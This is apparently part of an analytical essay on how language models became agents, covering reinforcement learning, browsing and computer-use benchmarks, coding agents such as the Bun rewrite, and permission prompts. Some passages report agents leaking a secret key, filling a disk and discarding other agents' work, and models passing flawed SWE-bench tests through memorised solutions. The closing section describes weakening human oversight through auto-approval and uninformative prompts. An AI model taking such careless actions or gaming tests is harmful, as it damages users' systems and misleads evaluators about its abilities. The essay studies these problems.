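Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. It reinforces habits such as working through a problem at length, checking intermediate results and going back after a mistake.

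If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will succeed at least once in eight attempts about a third of the time, while a model with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never succeed. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on a model that is already fairly good, and pretraining produced such a model. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* anticipates this difficulty, calling reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though better than the alternatives for learning to control complex systems.

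The essay also counts choosing how long to keep computing as a kind of action. A reasoning model makes this choice for every question, writing a few lines for an easy one and many pages for a hard one. By that definition, o1 was already slightly agentic, although it only returned text.

Developers then applied the same training to long tasks with tools. This is harder because an attempt with a hundred searches and clicks may receive only one reward, at the end. If the attempt succeeds, training reinforces its useless clicks along with the useful ones, so the model needs many more attempts to learn which actions help.

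### Deep research

OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT in February 2025. A user asks a question and receives a report with citations after 5 to 30 minutes, according to heise online's *OpenAI presents deep research*. The system runs on an early version of o3, a successor to o1, that OpenAI optimised for browsing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company trained it with the same reinforcement learning methods as o1, on tasks that required a web browser and Python. A computer could grade some of the tasks against known answers, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). The model learned to plan a search, click, scroll, read files, and backtrack when it found something unexpected.

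Auto-GPT had prompted GPT-4 to plan and to criticise its own plans. Deep research needed much less of this prompting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's deep research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it an "extremely simple agent", just o3 with a browser and Python. He wrote that OpenAI's staff often used it to find things to buy, and that it did this much better than older methods. OpenAI warned that deep research still presented wrong conclusions with confidence, though less often than earlier models.

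Deep research delivers only a report, so the user still makes any purchase. Karnofsky allowed a tool to take a fixed set of simple actions to collect data, but half an hour of self-directed browsing fits that exemption only loosely. The product is a good test of Branwen's argument about intelligence because the user wants only an answer, so any benefit from acting has to appear in the answer's quality.

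In one early result, OpenAI's deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. McKenna (2025), in *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam*, described this as a new standard of performance. But deep research could also look things up, so we can't tell from the score how much came from better reasoning.

### Access to the web and skill in searching it

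In April 2025 OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A question of this kind might ask for a novel narrated by a lighthouse keeper's daughter, whose author once taught in Tromsø and won a regional prize before 1990. Someone who has the title can check it in minutes, but finding it may mean going through hundreds of books. OpenAI compared models with different training:

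| System | Browser | Practice with reinforcement learning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | Chat | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Chat | 1.9% |
| o1 | No | Reasoning | 9.9% |
| Deep research | Yes | Reasoning and browsing | 51.5% |

Adding a browser alone raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.3 percentage points. o1, which had no browser, scored higher than GPT-4o with one, presumably by reasoning from facts it remembered. Deep research answered about half of the questions.

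The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT could not solve their questions with or without browsing. GPT-4o's low score is therefore partly a result of how they chose the questions. They also checked the questions against an early version of deep research, which removes some of the bias. Deep research scored 51.5%, but with much less computation per question it answered only about 10%.

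Deep research was trained in both reasoning and browsing, so the table can't separate their effects. *BrowseMaster* (2025) comes close to testing a model trained to reason but not specifically to browse. DeepSeek-R1 scored near zero on BrowseComp by itself. In the paper's scaffold, one model planned the search and another carried it out, and this system answered about 30% of a sample of 200 questions. A reasoning model can therefore get much of the benefit of the web without being trained specifically to browse, if people design the search procedure for it.

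These results suggest that access to information does little for a model that can't decide what to look for. The GAIA results from 2023 fit this explanation, since GPT-4 gained far more from plugins that a person picked than from choosing its own commands in Auto-GPT. Practice at reasoning supplied some of the missing judgement, and practice at browsing probably supplied more. The size of each contribution is uncertain because deep research and BrowseMaster used different underlying models.

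*BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a later test, compares the same models with and without tools on questions that require images as well as text. Most models answered about 10% of the questions correctly without tools and far more with them, but none passed 40%, while people scored 68.03%. This supports the prediction that a trained model gives better answers when it can choose its own searches. The test can't show how much of the improvement comes from the pages themselves and how much from choosing them, since the model gets both at once.

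Training a model to act can also help it outperform a much larger one. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to operate phones, computers and browsers, in versions with 27 and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It scored 64.1% on BrowseComp in July 2026, compared with 51.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, an older general model about 20 times as large. The 27-billion version also completed 73.6% of tasks on WebArena, where the best GPT-4 agent of 2023 completed 14.41%, though projects now differ in which WebArena tasks they count.

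### Screenshot, decision, click

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. For example, a user might ask it to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. The work proceeds in a cycle:

1. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's instruction.
2. The model outputs an action, such as click(300, 540), which means a click 300 pixels from the left of the screen and 540 from the top.
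3. The scaffold performs the click and takes another screenshot.
4. The cycle repeats until the model outputs DONE or FAIL, or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

Computer use is slower than having one program call another directly, but it works with software whose makers never planned for agents. Brockman made this argument when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen 2026), Brockman complains that developers had spent years painstakingly connecting models to programs that people could already use.

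*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets agents 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop running inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after each attempt. The tasks involve common software such as browsers, spreadsheets, email and image editors. A script checks the final state of the machine, for instance whether the agent has deleted a website's cookies. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the correct response is FAIL.

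Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, typically in about two minutes each. The best model in April 2024, GPT-4 working from a text description of everything on the screen, completed 12.24%. No model given only screenshots completed more than 5.80%. Models had trouble giving exact coordinates, repeated the same action and handled unexpected windows poorly.

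General ability did not carry over reliably to this work. Xie and colleagues noted that Claude 3 Opus had matched GPT-4's vision model on common tests, but when working from screenshots it completed 2.42% of the tasks, less than half as many as GPT-4's model. This favours Branwen's view that acting requires its own training.

### OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, for developers to test. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a browser on OpenAI's servers for jobs such as ordering groceries and booking restaurant tables. Operator's original version completed 32.6% of OSWorld tasks when allowed 50 steps, according to the leaderboard site Steel.dev.

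Comparing scores over time is misleading unless the step limit is the same. Xie and colleagues stopped agents after 15 steps, while most newer tests allow 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of tasks in 15 steps and 62.9% in 100, so the limit alone can account for a 20-point difference. The later rows below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies results from the benchmark's organisers.

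| Model, using screenshots | Date of result | Score with 15 steps | Score with more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six models | April 2024 | 5.8% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 14.9% | 22.0% (50 steps) |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | July 2025 | 26.0% | 31.3% (50 steps) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 42.9% | 62.9% (100 steps) |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | Not listed | 86.0% (100 steps) |

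Scores rose about sevenfold in 18 months under the same 15-step limit. The organisers revised the tasks in July 2025, which may explain a small part of the increase.

An agent passed the students' score of 72.36% in December 2025, when a system from the company Simular reached 72.6%. It ran each task ten times and picked the best result. This works in a virtual machine that researchers can copy and reset, but it is impractical for a task like buying a plane ticket, where each attempt would buy another ticket. By April 2026, models that didn't use this method had also passed the students' score. The highest score in August 2026 was 90.2%, from a system that could also write code.

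In the leaderboard's July 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 completed 9.1% of tasks in 15 steps, against 26.0% for the company's specialised computer-use model, even though o3 was the stronger reasoner. With 100 steps, o3 reached 23.0% and the specialised model 30.5%. Training in computer use therefore helped most when the models had few steps to recover from mistakes.

Pairing o3 with Jedi-7B, a model of about 7 billion parameters trained to find buttons and other items on a screen, raised o3's score from 23.0% to 51.0%. o3 could already work out what to do, but it often clicked in the wrong place. Clicking accurately was an important but narrow skill, and a small model could supply it.

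High scores on OSWorld don't imply that an agent can do office work. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, most tasks take fewer than ten steps, many don't need a graphical interface, and success often depends on interpreting ambiguous instructions. Some of the remaining failures may therefore occur because the agent interpreted the request differently than intended.

### Jobs that take people an hour or more

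*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the company's instructions, match receipts to emails and bank records, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may change the task halfway through, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

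Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the older OSWorld tasks but only 20.6% of these. It earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, which means it usually got a good part of the way. Errors that accumulate over a longer job explain much of the drop. The older tasks take about 30 steps. When Opus 4.8 could take only one action at a time, it averaged 190 steps on the new ones. If the new tasks were longer but otherwise no harder, the expected success rate would be

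0.835^(190/30) ≈ 32%

The actual rate in those runs was 18.5%, so the new tasks are also harder in other ways. Agents forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and failed to check their results. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. None of the models in the comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

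Some runs also caused damage. In two of them, the agent did its assigned task carelessly. One agent uploaded a software project along with a secret access key. The other saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or around $350 per completed task, which is more than most people earn in 1.6 hours. Costs fell within months. Steel.dev lists a Simular agent that completed 28.25% of tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. A person would still have to check which tasks it had failed.

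Scores also rose. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks in a run for which Anthropic modified some of the tasks and grading. Published figures for Claude Opus 5 range from 31.43% on Steel.dev to 44.33% on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Even so, the best agents of late 2026 scored well above June's 20.6%, although they failed more than half of the tasks.

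Speed became less of a problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and earned more partial credit. OpenAI's suggested uses include finding a paediatrician, hunting for an apartment, booking an appointment at a vehicle licensing office and filling in a tax return. People find these jobs tedious and can usually do something else while the agent works.

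Reliability remains the harder problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after this training. The trained models do better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models can solve more problems when given enough attempts. The base models could also already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models use.

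If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An invented example with two problems shows how training can improve the first measure and worsen the second.

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
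| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much better at problem A but removed its occasional success at problem B. The 2025 paper reports that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows in this way as training continues. It found that the six popular methods it tested performed similarly. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could give a model new ways of reasoning.

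*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for training on a curriculum of problems suited to the model's current level. A curriculum could work because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, but practice on easier problems may raise its chance of solving the hard one above zero. AlphaGo's self-play provided such a curriculum automatically, since its opponent was always about as strong as it was.

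Recent discoveries don't settle the dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. No solutions existed to copy, so the model did more than repeat what people had written. But a base model might have been able to produce each step, with only a tiny chance of combining them all. If so, reinforcement learning made a practically impossible result achievable without teaching the model any new steps.

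Whether training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable matters less for agents than for mathematics. A proof checker can pick the one correct proof out of 256, so a model that rarely succeeds is still useful. An agent usually gets one attempt, and one bad step out of 50 can ruin it, so greater dependability alone can make a useless agent useful.

### How much practice added to imitation

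Branwen was right that training models to act helps even when the user wants only an answer. Deep research and the gap between OpenAI's two models on OSWorld are good evidence for this. They also show a limit of the proof that an agent can always match a tool. GPT-4o with a browser had every option that deep research had for finding a page, but it could not use them well, and OpenAI had to train a model to do so.

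The essay underestimated how much a model could learn before it acted. It treats AlphaGo's study of human games as only a prelude to self-play. Language models got most of their general ability from the comparable stage, pretraining, which taught them physics and law as well as what a "Save" button does and how an expense claim works. Anthropic reported in 2024 that Claude had needed computer-use training on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, before it could handle others.

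According to Franzen, Brockman told reporters that in OpenAI's earliest days its researchers had discussed training an agent on pixels, keyboard and mouse. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, software for training agents in this way on games and websites. An agent that starts with random clicks will almost never complete a tax form, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The idea became practical only after models had been trained on enough text to make a sensible first attempt.

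Pretraining also remained important after the new methods arrived. OpenAI credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning for Astra's abilities. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, called Astra the company's largest training run and judged its improvement over the previous model from tests taken during pretraining, before the later training on long tasks. This supports Barak's view that predicting text provides most of a model's intelligence. Practice may still add a lot, because a stronger base model succeeds more often when it practices and so has more to learn from.

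The most surprising evidence against the 2016 essay comes from robotics. Branwen used a robot arm's grip as an example of a skill that could hardly be learned from passive data. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do, including unscrewing a bottle cap. It also outperformed most AI systems built for robotics on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 had practised acting in other settings, so text prediction alone doesn't explain these results. But the model did not need to learn each physical skill by trial and error, as Branwen's example implied it would.

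## From code completion to autonomous coding

Branwen predicted on economic grounds that customers who can buy either advice or finished work will choose the finished work. Programming is the clearest test of this, because developers could compare the two inside one product. The code-sharing site GitHub launched Copilot in 2021 as a coding assistant that suggested lines of code. By 2025, users could give it a written description of a bug and receive a fix. Completion and chat were still available alongside agents, often in the same subscription, so developers who preferred advice could keep using them.

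### From suggested lines to pull requests

The first Copilot sent the code around the cursor to a language model and showed a likely continuation in grey. The developer pressed Tab to accept it or kept typing to ignore it. This was close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, since the program showed an option and the person did everything else, including running the code. A chat panel added in 2023 could explain an error or write a whole function, but the developer still had to put the code in the right place and test it.

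Agents took over those chores. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent with its own command line, editor and browser. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that works in the developer's terminal, and GitHub gave Copilot an "agent mode" that edits files and runs commands. In May, OpenAI launched a version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, and GitHub launched a similar agent for Copilot. Rivals were copying each other within months, as Branwen's argument implies they would.

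According to GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active Copilot coding agent users* (2026), a user starts the Copilot coding agent by assigning it an issue (a written description of a bug or a wanted feature) or by tagging it in a comment. The agent edits the code and opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that other people review before someone merges them into the project. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) calls such agents asynchronous because they work alone until they finish. Synchronous agents, such as Claude Code on a laptop, work alongside the developer.

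An asynchronous agent pursues an outcome through many unattended steps. It acts freely on a copy of the project, and a person decides whether to apply its proposed changes to the original. This preserves part of what Karnofsky wanted from a tool, but the person reviews finished work instead of a plan.

### Why programming came first

Programmers can check code by running it. A coding agent that invents a function name gets an error message within seconds and can try again, whereas BabyAGI got no error message when it invented the temperatures in San Francisco. Many projects also have tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the correct one. Tests help an agent notice its errors, and they give reinforcement learning a reward that a computer can check.

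Mistakes in code are also unusually easy to undo. Developers save their work in commits, bundles of related changes that they can reverse later. A bad edit on a separate copy of the code wastes a few minutes, while a bad flight booking may not be refundable. Reversing a commit doesn't restore a live database that an agent has deleted or make a published key secret again, so mistakes are easier to undo when writing software than when operating it.

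Finally, programmers' files, commands and error messages were already text, so coding agents avoided the misplaced clicks that held back o3 on OSWorld. Models had also learned from a vast amount of public code during pretraining. Programmers were used to reviewing changes from strangers, so companies could add agents without inventing a new way to supervise them.

These advantages make programming a favourable case for Branwen's argument, so the success of coding agents doesn't imply that agents will soon take over work whose results are slow to check or impossible to reverse.

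### SWE-bench scores, from 2% to 95%

*SWE-bench* (2023), the best-known test of coding agents, consists of 2,294 problems taken from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, but never sees the tests used to check its work. It passes if its changes make previously failing tests succeed without breaking anything that worked. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

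| Date | Version | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Original | 1.96% |
| Early 2025 | Verified | 40–52% |
| About August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Verified | 95.5% |

The last score is for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and R&D World (2026) took it from Anthropic's own documentation. By then, OpenAI had stopped using the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious faults. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

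That percentage amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the test. A model that scores 95.5% fails only 22 or 23 problems, so it must pass about 60 of the faulty ones. Some of these passes may be good guesses, but others probably come from memorised solutions. The problems and their solutions are public, and every model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of them. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of one repair when given only the problem's ID number. OpenAI had a commercial reason to abandon a test on which Anthropic's models usually scored highest, although its examples of memorised answers include one from its own GPT-5.2.

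OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass. The scaffold also affects scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and let models process more text.

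Even a sound test checks only whether code works, while a project's maintainers also care whether it will be easy to maintain. METR (2026), the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, asked four maintainers to review 296 changes by AI agents without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that they would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some were badly written, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments.

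Newer tests try to grade quality directly. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produced working solutions to 56.8% of the tasks, but met the test's standards of design and taste as well on only 15.9% of them. Claude Fable 5 solved fewer tasks, 46.5%, but also met those standards on 29.1%, the best result in July 2026.

The flaws in SWE-bench therefore make its recent scores a poor guide to how much work an agent can do unaided, but they don't cast much doubt on the early rise in scores. A model that solved 2% of the problems in 2023 was useless as an independent programmer, and one that solved half of them in 2025 could save someone work, even if a reviewer rejected many of its changes.

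### Rewriting half a million lines

Large rewrites provide a different kind of evidence, because people can test whether the finished program runs. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. It suffered from crashes and memory leaks that another language, Rust, is designed to prevent. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude agents to translate it into Rust in 11 days.

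1. Jarred Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents.
2. Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. About 64 agents at a time then translated the rest. For each agent that wrote code, two more looked for bugs. These reviewers saw only the changes, and their instructions told them to assume that the code was wrong.
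4. The translation took about two days, but none of it would compile, which means turn into a program that runs. Agents fixed some 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*.
5. Agents kept fixing failures until Bun's whole test suite passed on six kinds of computer. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried the program and merged the changes.

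Work on this scale also showed a limit of undoing mistakes. Minutes after the full translation began, agents sharing one copy of the project interfered with each other's work by running commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands and divided the agents among four copies.

The tests were essential. They were written in a third language, so the same suite of more than a million checks could be run on both versions. Willison (2026) also attributes the success to a test suite that didn't depend on Bun's language. Still, the tests missed 19 known faults. In one, an instruction was inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of finished programs, so a feature worked during development and broke after release. Sumner fixed all 19, and the new version also fixed 128 older bugs.

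The computation would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, and says Bun would never have spent that year on a rewrite. The alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one at a time. The agents therefore made a project worthwhile that nobody would otherwise have attempted, rather than taking a year's work away from three people.

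Nobody could have approved more than a million added lines one at a time. Sumner read samples of the output and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong, so tests and other agents did most of the checking. Branwen had predicted this change, in which one person's judgement covers far more work. But it also followed Karnofsky's advice, in that it came after a small trial and under thorough tests.

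Agents have also written a program of similar size from scratch. OpenAI describes a new product of about a million lines of code that three engineers built with Codex in five months. They merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or about 3.5 per engineer per day.

Both accounts come from companies that sell the tools involved. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of one of its models. OpenAI sells Codex. The programs exist, so there is little reason to doubt that agents can do such work. Sumner's estimate of how long people would have taken is much less certain, and companies seldom publicise failed projects.

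### The share of code that AI writes

InfoQ (2026) reports that autonomous agents write 35% of the pull requests merged by the engineering team at Cursor, which sells an AI code editor. Claude Code accounts for about 4% of all commits on GitHub, according to METR (2026). METR's figure counts only one agent, but it covers developers in general rather than the staff of a company that sells agents.

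Neither figure measures how independently the agents work. An engineer who asks for a change, rejects the first attempt and accepts the second has directed the work, even though AI wrote every line.

### Trials of developers with and without AI

In 2025 METR ran the best-known independent trial of AI coding tools. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still thought it had saved them 20%.

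METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, and new participants took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so chance could explain either result. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people.

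Developers turned down paid work on projects they had chosen themselves because they didn't want to give up AI. Their refusals spoiled the experiment, but they are evidence of demand. They don't prove that AI makes developers more productive, since the first trial showed that people can enjoy a tool that slows them down.

Estimates based on finished work tend instead to be too high. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long an unaided engineer would have taken to do the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit. Epoch AI applied a similar method to the core contributors to OpenAI's Codex project. It estimated that on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors did more than an unaided engineer could have done in 24 hours, up from 2% of days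 a year earlier.

These methods assume that someone would otherwise have done the same work by hand. Comparing the 11 days of Sumner's rewrite with a year of work by hand makes the gain look enormous, but Bun's team would have spent that year on other things. For this reason, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, it asked how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked.

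### More code than finished software

The study by Demirer and colleagues follows code through to release. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and uses records from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, to identify when they adopted each kind of AI. The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding synchronous agents brought the increase to 140%, and asynchronous agents brought it to 180%. The gain shrinks as the code approaches the public:

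| Output | Level after adopting all the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* explains that the last figure reflects only autocomplete and synchronous agents, because asynchronous agents can't release software themselves. App stores showed the same pattern, as the number of new apps rose but their total use didn't.

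Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. With that value, and equal weights chosen here for simplicity, output at one stage is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the code arriving from the previous stage and *H* is human effort. Both start at 1, so *Y* is 1 too. If AI raises *X* to 2.8 and people work as before, *Y* rises to only 1.24. An unlimited supply of code would raise it to 1.26. This is the same kind of limit as in Amdahl's law.

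The study isn't a randomized trial, so developers may adopt AI just as they start a busy period. The researchers tried to rule this out by checking that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption. The data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

### Value or pressure from sellers

Companies sell completion and agents in one subscription, so revenue can't easily show whether agents beat completion. Usage is more informative. In March 2025, Cursor had 2.5 times as many Tab completion users as agent users. A year later, it had twice as many agent users as Tab users, according to Cursor figures reported by InfoQ.

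Companies that sell coding tools encouraged this switch to agents. Cursor made its agent the default way of working, according to Sacra's *Cursor Shifts to Agentic IDE*. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds cohorts for AI adoption* (2026) encourages managers to track users as they "graduate from code-first usage into agent-first and multi-agent workflows". Some developers probably count as agent users because the agent was the default or because their managers were tracking adoption.

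Making an agent the default can get people to try it, but has less influence on whether they keep its work. LeadDev reports that a University of Chicago study found companies merged 39% more pull requests once Cursor's agent was their default, without reversing more of them later. The study compared only 24 organisations that used the agent with eight that didn't. In a recent eight-week sample of public GitHub projects by Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, people merged 68.2% of the Copilot agent's pull requests and rejected or abandoned the rest.

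According to Cursor, the most active tenth of its users account for nearly two-thirds of the text its models process. Most of them run more than one agent at a time, compared with a quarter of moderately active users. Developers therefore differ widely in how much they use agents, and a count of users overstates how much the typical developer has changed.

The timing of adoption is the best evidence that agents' usefulness mattered more than their promotion. Auto-GPT was free and famous in 2023, and Devin attracted wide attention in 2024, yet most Cursor users still preferred completion in March 2025. Agents overtook completion during the following year, as models became much better at finishing tasks. Branwen had made an exception for agents that are considerably worse than tools, and we would expect this delay if that exception is right.

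In programming, then, people adopted agents mainly because they were useful, and sellers sped up the change. Branwen was right that people would hand over the work once an agent could do it well enough. The evidence is weaker for the larger economic claim that agents give their users a decisive advantage over everyone else. Agents multiplied the amount of code, but releases rose by less than a third because people still had to review and finish the work. Companies therefore have a strong reason to spend less human time on each approval.

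## Permission prompts and the human in the loop

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company chose this as a safe default, although users could not start a large task and walk away. With these prompts, Claude Code worked like Karnofsky's tool at each step but was an agent over the whole session. How much of a tool's safety it kept depended on how people responded to the prompts, and Anthropic published data on this in February and August 2026.

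### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning the agent never stopped for permission. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

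Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which newcomers approve each action and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. Users interrupted most often, in 32% of cases, to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% of cases because Claude was slow or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

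Short turns are easy to watch, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. These questions keep a person involved only if Claude can detect when it needs help, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

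The February data also cover agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

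The 0.8% is less reassuring for a long job than for a single action. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, which they are not, an agent that made 100 tool calls would have a chance of

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

of taking at least one.

Anthropic used these results to advise policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action, which it said would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in that advice. The February data didn't show whether approval prevents harm, but an experiment Anthropic published in August tested this.

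### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate had been 93% in an earlier Anthropic report cited by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Stronger evidence of carelessness is that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

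Approval fatigue is the habit of agreeing to one permission request after another. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

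Many prompts also give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that human review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do, so even a careful reader could approve something harmful.

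### One dangerous command per session

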